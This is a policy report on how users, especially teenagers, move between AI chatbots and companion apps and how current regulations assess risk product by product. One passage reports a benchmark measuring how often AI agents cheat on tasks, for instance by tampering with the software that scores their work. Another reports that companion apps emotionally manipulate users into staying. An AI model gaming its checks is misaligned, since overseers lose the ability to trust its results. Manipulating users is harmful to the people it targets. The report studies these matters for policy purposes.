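| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm material, worldwide | 642 | 28 | No rule on self-harm | 2 |
| Australian children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

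Character.AI had the most safeguards of the four and also by far the most reports. The number of reports is a poor guide to danger because it depends on how many people use a service, how easily they can complain and what the rules forbid. Chub AI's terms, for example, did not mention self-harm, so self-harm content could not violate them.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and a safeguard may exist but not work well. Character.AI told eSafety that it directed users to sources of help, but referrals were rare when Liao and colleagues tested it alongside Replika.

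The differences became more important when Character.AI, the most popular of the four services and the one with the most safeguards, closed open-ended chat to under-18s. A child who looked for a replacement among the other three, as they were in September 2025, would have found none that pointed users to help. Chai and Nomi have since told the regulator about improvements made or planned, including better detection of self-harm material on Nomi. Chai also stopped offering free access in Australia in March 2026, which may deter some children.

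Before withdrawing from Australia on 1 October 2025, Chub AI said it had blocked explicit companions there. But some searches brought up a message telling people to use a VPN, which Pornhub did not suggest to its visitors.

### Small role-play sites

Teenagers who leave the large services can also find much smaller ones. Reporters at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms for a June 2026 investigation and found characters built around incest, bullying, coercion and self-harm, including a popular one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". On many sites, users only had to tick a box to confirm their age. The reporters did not score the sites or sample characters at random, so their review shows that such characters are easy to reach but does not measure how often users encounter them.

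They also describe a more systematic comparison by Julian De Freitas, who led the study of Replika's update. He analysed 1,200 farewells on the six most downloaded companion apps and found that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. If manipulative products retain users better than careful ones, users could gradually become concentrated on the manipulative products, even if they were equally likely to try either kind. This is speculative, because ending a conversation is not the same as leaving a service.

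### Differences within one company

People can also encounter a less safe product when they switch between products from the same company. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and they can cheat by, for instance, tampering with the software that scores their work.

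*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often AI agents cheated in a test covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The gap between the two Google models was therefore almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the test. These figures measure the conduct of agents, not harm to people who talk to chatbots. They support only the point that one company's products can differ as much as rival companies' products do.

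### How many people use more than one chatbot

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. Among all adults, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.AI. The survey gives no figure for people who use several, but if everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini is among the 49%, then at least 44 + 24 − 49 = 19% of adults use both, or about two in five chatbot users. The shares for all seven products add up to 116%, an average of nearly 2.4 products per chatbot user.

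These estimates could be off by a few points because only half the sample answered the question about Gemini and some people may have answered inconsistently. The survey asked which chatbots people "ever use", so someone who opens Gemini twice a year counts as a user.

Surveys of more enthusiastic users find higher rates of using several products. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 17.6% of 170 active users relied on a single product, and the average number used was 2.83, but the sample was unusually interested in technology. In a questionnaire for *LLMartini* (2025), a project to build a tool for using several models together, 93% of users reported using at least two, and about two-thirds of those used exactly two. PYMNTS (2026), a trade publication, reports that heavy users try several assistants while lighter users tend to settle on one. Aigazine reports that 68% of ChatGPT's users use only ChatGPT,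 but that figure seems to come from website visits, which would miss people who use a rival's phone app.

The American survey can't show how many people use both a general-purpose chatbot and a companion service, the combination that matters most here. Anything from none to all of Character.AI's users could also use ChatGPT. Any overlap is probably larger among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 7% of those aged 18 to 29 use Character.AI and 61% use ChatGPT.

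In the Australian regulator's 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion at some point, but only 8% had used a companion, so at most 8% could have used both.

Many more children had confided in a chatbot. Of those who had used either kind, 22% had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives, which is about 17% of all the children surveyed. Even if every child who had used a companion was among them, more than half of those who confided had done so only with a general-purpose chatbot. These children are in the same position as the fifteen-year-old before her friend recommended the companion service. So more children might bring a habit of confiding to a companion than have used one so far.

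Surveys that define companions more loosely can report much higher use. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute in which four in five British 18- to 24-year-olds had used an AI companion. A gap that large is probably due more to how the surveys defined a companion than to any difference between Britain and Australia.

### How often people switch

Switching is harder to measure than multiple use. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 8 of the 19 people who used Mistral's chatbot had switched to it from another, a higher share than for Claude. Claude users who used more products tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a correlation of −0.39). Some of them may have been looking for a better chatbot rather than choosing a different one for each task. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* favours the second explanation, describing people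 who switch by task.

That article also reports that ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March 2026 and was 46.4% by the end of May, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. This doesn't necessarily mean that people left ChatGPT, since its share also falls when new users choose a rival.

Diaries could show when and why people change products. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) followed ten people for four days. All of them used several models, and most were in their twenties and technically skilled. Four days was long enough to record their routines but not to see how they react when a product changes its price or gets worse. The paper recommends following people for several months to study those reactions. There appears to be no published measure of how often teenagers switch chatbots, or how many use several in the same week.

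### Weighting each product by its use

An assessor with data on both safety and use can combine them by weighting each product's test result by its share of use:

R = Σ wⱼ × bⱼ

Here wⱼ is product j's share of all use and bⱼ is the share of its test conversations that went badly. The weights can change the result a lot. In Brewster and colleagues' test, the median companion service had 1.8 million visits a month, and the median general-purpose chatbot had about 152 million. The table below assumes every chatbot had the median number of visits for its type, and counts a conversation as falling short if it missed the top mark for appropriateness.

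| How the conversations are weighted | Weight on companion services | Conversations that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Every test conversation counts equally | 60% | 53.3% |
| By monthly visits | 1.7% | 17.7% |
| By visits, if crises are 20 times as common per visit to a companion | 26% | 32.7% |

The first average mostly reflects which products the researchers chose to test. The second reflects which products people use, but many visits have nothing to do with a crisis. The figure of 20 in the last row is invented, to show how much the answer depends on something that visits do not measure. Medians also make this calculation crude, because a few very large services can account for most visits. Character.AI had about 184 million visits a month around the time of its ban.

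Hours would usually be better weights than visits or users. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day and opened Character.AI once would count as one user of each. Heavy users can also account for a disproportionate share of the time. The developer of OpenCharacter told the Bureau that its average user spent about 30 minutes a day there and the top 1% spent three to four hours, so the top 1% accounted for 6–8% of the time.

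Weighting products by their share of total use is suitable for estimating how much harm occurs now. To estimate the effect of a safeguard, evaluators should weight products by diversion ratios, the proportions of departing users who move to each alternative. If the people who leave spread across other products in proportion to visits, about 17.7% of their crisis conversations would get inadequate responses, compared with 77.8% if they all chose another companion service.

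### Why a test score is not a harm rate

A test score is the chance of a bad reply to a particular kind of message. To turn it into a rate of harm, an assessor needs two more numbers:

harm per hour = crisis messages per hour × chance of a bad reply × chance that a bad reply causes harm

Researchers who test crisis replies send a crisis message every time, so they don't learn how often real users send one. Suppose people have 100 crisis conversations with general-purpose chatbots for every ten with companion services, which is possible because so many more people use the general-purpose ones. At the rates Brewster and colleagues found, users would get a poor response in about 17 of the 100 and about 8 of the ten. The safer, general-purpose chatbots would then produce about twice as many poor conversations, although each user would still be better off with them.

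Even the chance of a bad reply may differ outside the test. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of questions about eating and body weight, acknowledges that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and that paid versions may behave differently from the free ones it used. The study's invented teenagers were also fairly simple. Real teenagers may hint at a problem for weeks, or have a long history with a chatbot that affects its replies.

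The chance that a bad reply causes harm depends on the user as well as the product, so carry-over can raise that chance. Carry-over could also increase the number of crisis messages without changing the product's test score, because someone used to confiding in a careful chatbot may write about her despair more often.

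## What current rules require to be assessed

None of the main AI and online-safety rules appears to require anyone to measure how many people move between chatbots or what happens to them afterwards. Most make a company responsible for its own model or service. Some set the same requirements for a whole class of products, which can make moving between those products less dangerous.

| Rule or inquiry | What someone has to assess | Who does it | How other companies' products come in |
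|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | One model | Its developer, who reports to the EU's AI Office | Developers may compare capabilities |
| EU Digital Services Act | One very large service | Its provider, with outside audits | A yearly overview summarises the separate assessments |
| California's SB 243 | No overall risk; a yearly count of crisis referrals | The operator | Same duties for all companion chatbots |
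| China's Interim Measures | One service (in the 2025 draft) | Its provider | Same duties for all such services |
| UK plan of June 2026 | Users' ages | The provider | Same age limit for one kind of chatbot |
| US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 orders | Seven companies' practices | The Commission, from their answers | Similar questions for all seven |

### Advanced models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and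 colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies. The people who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15, according to a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The chapter applies to models, not to the products built on them. Developers should still consider the software that they can foresee surrounding a model, and they have to monitor the model in their own products. OpenAI would have to look at how its model behaves in ChatGPT, and to some extent in a teddy bear that another firm builds on the model, but the chapter places no duties on the bear's maker.

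Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. They must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health, but these count only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities. A companion chatbot doesn't need an advanced model to agree with a despairing teenager that nothing will get better, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the chapter doesn't cover this harm.

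Under current rules, developers are most likely to consider a user's move between products after harm has occurred. If a model's involvement led to someone's death, the developer must file a first report within ten days of learning of it. The report must describe the chain of events as far as the developer knows it. This could include the person's use of an earlier chatbot, but the developer would have to find out about it.

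### Where the code compares models

Several provisions in the code (Samwald et al.) tell developers to look beyond the model they are assessing. The code lists market analysis as one way to gather background information, and gives the capabilities of other available models as an example of what to study. It also suggests surveys of a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. A developer could use such a survey to ask which other chatbots people use, but is not required to.

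A more consequential comparison lets developers skip some duties, such as outside evaluations, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have reached the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment under it. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer cannot skip these duties if it foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or knows of a difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

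To make this comparison, a developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its parameters if someone else made it, so most developers will probably use their own earlier models. The comparison covers the model and not what people do when they leave it, so a new model could pass even if its safeguards drove many users to a worse product.

The code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. It doesn't depend on how many people use either model or how safe each one is for its users.

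Two other provisions come closer to covering several products together. A developer may write a single report for several models if it can't explain the risks of one without the others, which would allow a limited assessment of a company's portfolio. Developers also have to report whether a model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape". That phrase could cover users moving from one product to another, but the code's examples are all technical, such as new model designs and cheaper ways to train.

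### Developers' clauses about rivals

Some developers have gone further in their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

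Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar footnote in 2025. It said the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already created a serious risk, because Anthropic's own model would add little to that risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies often revise these documents. In *Government Has a Choice*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist refers to Anthropic's later "walk-back" of its policy's central pledge.

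These clauses concern marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what rivals' models already make possible. They mainly address people who want to do something dangerous, such as build a weapon. The reasoning assumes that anyone the careful company refuses will use the careless company's model. This amounts to assuming, without measurement, that the diversion ratio in the break-even condition is close to 1. That may be reasonable for a determined attacker, who needs to find only one unguarded model.

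It would be a poor assumption for companion users. Some of them stop using companions when they lose one, and the ratio for American adult sites was about 0.5. The clauses also treat a dangerous rival only as a reason to relax safeguards. A count of users who move could instead give a company good reason to keep a safeguard, however bad the alternatives are, if it shows that few people leave because of it.

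### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, so this law fits the harms of companion chatbots better than the AI Act does.

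On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

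It is not yet clear whether OpenAI will have to assess all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, and ordinary chats don't necessarily involve a search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also be legally required to assess. If that argument fails, the assessment might not cover a teenager's conversations about despair, even though they take place in a designated product.

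Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that the law could also cover large AI models built into a service already on the list. The chatbot Grok, which is part of X, is an obvious candidate.

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires each provider's assessment to be "specific to their services". PPC Land's *Systemic risk* lists the five factors that providers must weigh, all of which are features of the provider's own service: recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices.

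The wording could cover some harms to people who switch from another AI product, because providers must also assess risks arising from how people use the service. If people arrive at ChatGPT already used to trusting a chatbot's answers, that affects how they use ChatGPT, so OpenAI could include it in its assessment. Harm to people who have left for another company's chatbot is much harder to fit under this wording.

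### A yearly overview of separate assessments

The law also requires an annual report on the most prominent risks across all the very large services, which seems closer to a cross-product assessment. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, published the second report in July. It draws on audits, outside research and companies' assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, and mentions concerns about the effects of chatbots on minors' mental wellbeing. It covers the year to 16 February 2026, so the next report is the earliest that could include ChatGPT's first assessment.

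Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, criticises the first of these reports for summarising what companies had written without examining how risks differed between services. A regulator would struggle to combine the companies' assessments because Snapchat rates the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale.

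Meta assesses Facebook and Instagram separately. It rated the risk from child sexual abuse material before safeguards at tier 5 on Facebook and tier 4 on Instagram, and the risk after safeguards at tier 2 on both. These ratings could help readers compare the two services, but they don't show how many people use both or whether a restriction on one changes behaviour on the other.

Watolla's paper also suggests a reason for caution about looking across products. X described itself as part of a "multi-platform risk environment" that bad actors exploit, and Watolla argues that this description shifted responsibility away from the company. X was probably right that risks move between platforms, but a company can use that to excuse what happens on its own platform.

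### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its company markets it, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as some video game characters and voice assistants.

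Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

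Each operator applies the three-hour reminder rule only to its own chatbot, so a teenager who spends two hours on one service and then two on another could talk to companions for four hours without a reminder. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several more laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The laws also penalise companies for harming children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). If the session limits also apply to each product separately, teenagers who reach the limit on one could continue on another.

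SB 243 doesn't require anyone to test whether the protocols work. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters over this and other changes. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports.

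These figures will cover many companies but show little about movement between them. Suppose referrals fall by 2,000 on one service and rise by 1,000 on another. Half of the missing users may have moved to the second service, or the second company may have become better at detecting a crisis. The reports can't include personal information, so they couldn't be used to follow individuals between services. A high number of referrals could also be a good sign, because a chatbot that never recognises a crisis issues none.

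### China's rules for human-like AI

China's Interim Measures apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction by simulating a human personality. Yuan and colleagues report that five state agencies issued them in April 2026. Providers may not induce emotional dependence or offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The rules also cover how providers respond when a user is at risk.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would make providers responsible for assessing their own services, for instance when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Here too, each service is assessed separately, though the thresholds are far lower than the EU's 45 million.

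The Measures include requirements on copying data and giving notice before a service ends, as well as ways to appeal. These can make a move less painful and help people take their records with them, but providers don't have to find out where people went or whether the next service was safe. The Measures also left companies to decide how to withdraw their characters, so notice periods and access to old conversations varied between services. Users complained about this variation, among other things.

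### The UK's plan for role-play chatbots

In June 2026, the UK government announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that teenagers could keep using mainstream chatbots, which would have to confirm that users were over 18 before enabling sexually explicit features. The government had not yet announced its wider measures on chatbots and was still considering services such as therapy apps.

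The plan divides chatbots by their main purpose, but teenagers could easily move from one kind to another. Critics told the government that the plan would miss general companion apps on which users create their own characters and become emotionally dependent on them. A teenager who lost access to a romantic chatbot could perhaps build a similar character on one of those apps. The app's explicit features would be locked, but the attachment might be just as strong.

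Britain also has separate safety standards for AI products in schools. Under these standards, developers should not imply that a product has emotions, cultivate personal relationships with pupils, or use phrases such as "No one else will understand". A pupil could therefore use a restrained AI tutor at school and a much more intimate chatbot at home, with each product complying with the rules for its setting.

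### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

Its announcement listed topics such as how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits, but not where users go when they leave. The orders still allow one agency to compare rival companies' confidential answers, which no individual company could do. They therefore come closest of these regimes to a study of a market portfolio, although they did not cover Replika and many smaller companion services.

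The orders create no continuing duty to assess anything. Such studies can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

### Why a common floor is not a joint assessment

California's law sets a minimum that every product in a class must meet. If the fifteen-year-old lived there, her companion service would have to refer her to a crisis line, just as her first chatbot did. The law would make switching products safer for her even if no one knew she had switched, but only as far as the company complied and only for the failures the law covers.

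In the worked example, if a common rule halved the rate of incidents on product B as well as on product A, the total would fall from 2.0 to 1.4, and B's existing users would benefit too.

But suppose half of the 120 hours that went to B then moved on to product C, which the rule did not cover and which had 20 incidents per 1,000 hours. The 60 hours left on B would produce 0.3 incidents and the 60 on C would produce 1.2. With the 0.8 on A, the total would be 2.3. A and B would comply fully, and their test results would look excellent. Only an assessment that included C and measured the hours spent there could detect the increase or show whether the benefit to B's existing users outweighed it.

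### What falls outside each regime

The Digital Services Act requires only very large services to assess systemic risks, as the European Board for Digital Services confirms, and most companion services are too small to qualify. Even Character.AI had only about a quarter as many monthly users worldwide in October 2026 as it would need in the EU alone. The AI Act's duties for advanced models also do not cover a company that builds a companion on someone else's model or trains a modest one of its own.

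SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion platform available to a user in California, whatever the operator's size or location. That includes a foreign developer working alone, but the state would have to find the developer and enforce a judgment abroad. American states faced a similar difficulty with XVideos. Britain's plan will also have to deal with small services. CMS notes that the developers who sought teenage users after Character.AI's ban could build their services quickly and run them cheaply.

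Models that people run on their own computers are the hardest for current rules to cover. Michael Geist expects teenagers who lose access to the main chatbots to turn to such models or to offshore services with no safety staff. SB 243 regulates whoever makes a companion platform available, which may not include someone who publishes a model's parameters for others to download. The same question arises under China's rules, which place duties on service providers.

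The AI Act applies to the developer of a downloadable model if the model is advanced enough. Under the code, that developer has to consider how easily people could remove the model's safeguards, but can't see how people use the model once they have downloaded it. Most home computers can run only smaller models, which the Act may not cover.

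## Whether regulators should assess groups of products

People who argue over chatbot laws for children often rely on claims about where children would go if they lost access to a chatbot. They disagree about this, and so about what governments should do. Evaluating any single chatbot would not settle these disagreements, which is the main reason to consider assessing products together.

### Three predictions about where users go

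*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), by researchers at New York University, warns that age-check laws could drive children to the chatbots with the least protection. It cites state laws on adult sites and the experience of Britain, where noncompliant sites gained many visitors in the month after age checks began. Children who lost access to a mainstream chatbot might turn to a foreign service that regulators can't reach, or run a model at home.

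The researchers weigh three policies: a separate chatbot for under-18s, stricter filters for minors within a single chatbot, and a duty on companies to test their products and show how they reduce harm. They raise the risk of displacement only for the separate chatbot, because teenagers might see it as inferior. But stricter filters could cause displacement too, since they would give teenagers much the same restricted chatbot.

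The evidence from adult sites supports only part of their warning, since most of the time users shifted to other sites went to two well-known rivals rather than to obscure ones. It also covers only adults, so nobody knows whether children ended up seeing worse material.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes banning minors from chatbots. It argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that a ban would cut children off from support available at any hour, and that children often get around bans. One of the main proposals it criticizes is the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill. The bill would require companion services to verify that every user is an adult and to exclude any minors they found, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*.

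ITIF's two objections apply to different children, because a child who gets around the ban keeps the support. To judge the bill, lawmakers would need to know how many children would get around the ban, how many would lose support, and how many would move to another product. ITIF does not predict that those who move would choose something worse, but the James Madison Institute, another think tank, argues that the GUARD Act would push teenagers from platforms with crisis protocols to platforms with none. That is plausible for teenagers who lose a general-purpose chatbot. It is less convincing for those who lose a companion service, because companion services rarely referred teenagers to help in Brewster and colleagues' test.

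Instead of bans, ITIF wants targeted safeguards such as crisis referrals, parental controls and a "child flag". A parent would set the flag once on a child's device, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. This would work better than parental controls when a child moves between chatbots, because those controls apply only to the chatbot where a parent set them. The flag would apply on every service that checked for it, although a careless provider could ignore it.

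In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) argues that a company that makes its AI companion safer and less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, which discourages any company from going first. She proposes a minimum safety standard for every competitor. Companies would have to prove that a companion was safe before launch, and a regulator could recall one that turned out to be dangerous.

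Bernstein does not estimate how many users a safer company would lose. If the number is small, a company can act alone without losing much business and has little excuse not to. Her two tools would affect migration differently. A floor makes moving less dangerous, but a recall of companions for minors removes a whole class of products, and any child who still wants one has to look among the services the recall missed. She also suggests a milder recall, modelled on remote software fixes for cars, in which an update disables a harmful feature but leaves the product available.

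She suggests that Apple and Google could remove the apps of companies that operate from abroad from American app stores, and that payment companies could refuse to serve those companies. This could lower the diversion ratio to foreign services even if no court could reach their owners. It would have less effect on free websites and none on models that people have already downloaded.

The break-even condition helps show where the three positions differ, though each could be right about different users. The New York University researchers fear a high diversion ratio to products with high harm rates. ITIF fears that some children will stop using such products altogether and be worse off, a harm that the simple version of the condition sets at zero. Bernstein expects many users to leave a company that acts alone, but far fewer if its rivals must meet the same standard.

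### Objections to assessing products together

A company can help measure a harm without being liable for it. It could reasonably object to being blamed for what a rival's chatbot says to its former users, since it didn't design that chatbot and can't fix it. OpenAI, for example, could count the hours of use ChatGPT loses because of a new safeguard and the bad replies the safeguard prevents, and leave a regulator to find out what people do with those hours. A company should still be responsible for its own part in a user's departure, such as closing a service without notice or offering a companion that pleads with its user to rebuild it elsewhere.

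A more serious worry is that companies will use displacement as an excuse to avoid paying for safeguards, by arguing that their users would only go somewhere worse. Some developers have already reserved the right in their safety frameworks to relax requirements when a rival is careless. Regulators can't dismiss the argument, because users do sometimes move to worse products. They could require any company that relies on this argument to prove it with measurements, and to keep the safeguard until it has.

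That proof would be hard to find for a mild safeguard. In the worked example, if half of the departing hours went to product B, B would need more than six times A's original rate of incidents to cancel the safeguard's benefit. If a government closed A altogether and the same share moved to B, just over twice A's original rate would cancel the benefit. Displacement is therefore a weak reason to leave out a crisis message. It is a strong objection to a ban, and a government that proposes one should have to estimate diversion too. Even if a company proved that displacement would cancel a safeguard's benefit, it might only have shown that B needs the same safeguard.

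Products also change faster than regulators can assess them. Small developers were advertising to teenagers soon after Character.AI announced its ban, and some of their services may be gone before an official report on them appears. Rather than assess every possible destination, a regulator could track which chatbots people were actually moving to and run a standard set of tests on those. Liao and colleagues point out that nobody had a reproducible way to compare companion apps and general-purpose chatbots under identical conditions in a crisis. Their automated test should be fairly cheap to repeat every few months. Tracking would work less well for very small services. One with 400 users would probably never appear in a sample of the population, so regulators would have to find it through complaints, journalists or the forums where people recommend it.

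The last difficulty is that the data belong to competing companies. Bernstein answers a related complaint, that monitoring products after launch is too burdensome, by noting that companies already collect such data for advertising and training their models. In her view, the question is whether they must share it. Her answer works for hours of use and complaints, but not for movement between products, which no single company's records contain. To combine records from several companies, a regulator would have to match people's identities across services where they had confided very private things.

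A better approach would be to get the data from consenting users, as Comscore did for adult sites. Even then, privacy limits what researchers can learn. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, explains that detecting a growing reliance on a companion requires observing the intimate conversations in which it develops, and recommends collecting as little data as possible. Most volunteers could therefore share only which chatbots they opened and for how long, and a smaller group could also share their conversations.

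### How American tobacco law counts switching

American regulators already assess how people move between products in the tobacco industry. Under a 2009 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a new tobacco product only if selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The U.S. Code requires the agency to weigh the risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who don't use the product. It must consider whether existing tobacco users become more or less likely to stop, and whether non-users become more or less likely to start. The FDA must also apply this test to its own restrictions on tobacco advertising.

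The test concerns only health, according to the legal analysis *What Is “Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health”* (2020). On that reading, if a rule led smokers to switch to illegal cigarettes, the switch would count against the rule only to the extent that it harmed their health.

Leaving aside people who use both products, a new product passes a simplified version of the test if

S × (c − z) > N × z

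Here S is the number of people who switch completely from an old product to the new one, c is the harm the old product does to each user, and z is the harm the new one does to each user. N is the number of people who take up the new product but would otherwise have used nothing. The left side is the harm that switching prevents, and the right side is the harm to new users.

The FDA's decision on ZYN shows how much of this a regulator can measure in practice. ZYN is a brand of nicotine pouches, which people place between the gum and the lip. Swedish Match applied in March 2020 to sell 20 versions, in ten flavours and two strengths. The law requires the FDA to refuse such an application unless the company shows a net benefit.

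FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025) reports that chemists tested nicotine pouches for 42 harmful substances and found 36 at levels too low to quantify. The reviewers concluded that smokers who switched completely to the pouches would greatly reduce their risk.

To estimate switching, the company had ZYN users record their tobacco use every day for ten weeks. By the end, 83 of 346 people, or 24%, had switched completely to ZYN. But 49% of users had left the study early, and the company reported results only for those who finished, probably the most committed users. If the 346 were the people who finished, and none of those who left had switched, the rate would be about 12%. The FDA's reviewers also thought 24% was probably too high and expected only modest switching.

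The diary study could not show how many non-users would start, because everyone in it already used tobacco. The FDA relied instead on a survey by the company, in which 90% of 807 young adults who had never used tobacco put their chance of buying ZYN at 1% or less. It also used a national survey of middle and high school students. In 2024, 1.8% of them said they currently used nicotine pouches, up from 1.1% in 2022.

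Swedish Match did not supply a model of the products' effect on the population, and the FDA did not calculate the total effect. It judged that the benefit to adults who switched outweighed the risk to young people, provided that the company limited its marketing. The FDA authorised the products in January 2025, nearly five years after the application, and said it might withdraw the authorisation if many more young people started using them. The same test can also lead to refusals. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 34 e-cigarettes but none with sweet flavours, and the Supreme Court has largely upheld some of its refusals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*.

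In June 2026, the FDA also let Swedish Match advertise that using ZYN instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases. To get permission, the company had to show that the pouches would benefit the population as people actually use them. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Positive After FDA’s Zyn Hearing* reports that the FDA's advisers had doubted the claim would lead many smokers to switch. NCHR, a health research group, objected that young people often use pouches alongside cigarettes or e-cigarettes rather than as a replacement.

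The agency dealt with this uncertainty by limiting the permission to five years. FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026) requires the company to track how many people take up ZYN, how many use it alongside other products and how many switch completely. If the claim stops benefiting the population, for example because many more young people start, the agency can withdraw permission early (FDA, 2026). The most useful part of the precedent for chatbots is that Swedish Match has to find out what its customers do with rivals' products without being held responsible for the harm those products cause.

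### Where the comparison with AI fails

Congress stated in the tobacco law that the law sets no precedent for any other industry, according to a note in the U.S. Code. American regulators therefore can't treat it as authority to apply the same test to chatbots.

ITIF rejects the comparison with tobacco for another reason. It argues that cigarettes harm children whatever the brand, whereas the harm from chatbots varies by product. That is a good reason not to regulate every chatbot like a cigarette, but it does not count against the population test, which is useful when some products are more harmful than others. The number of smokers who switched to ZYN mattered only because ZYN is less harmful than cigarettes.

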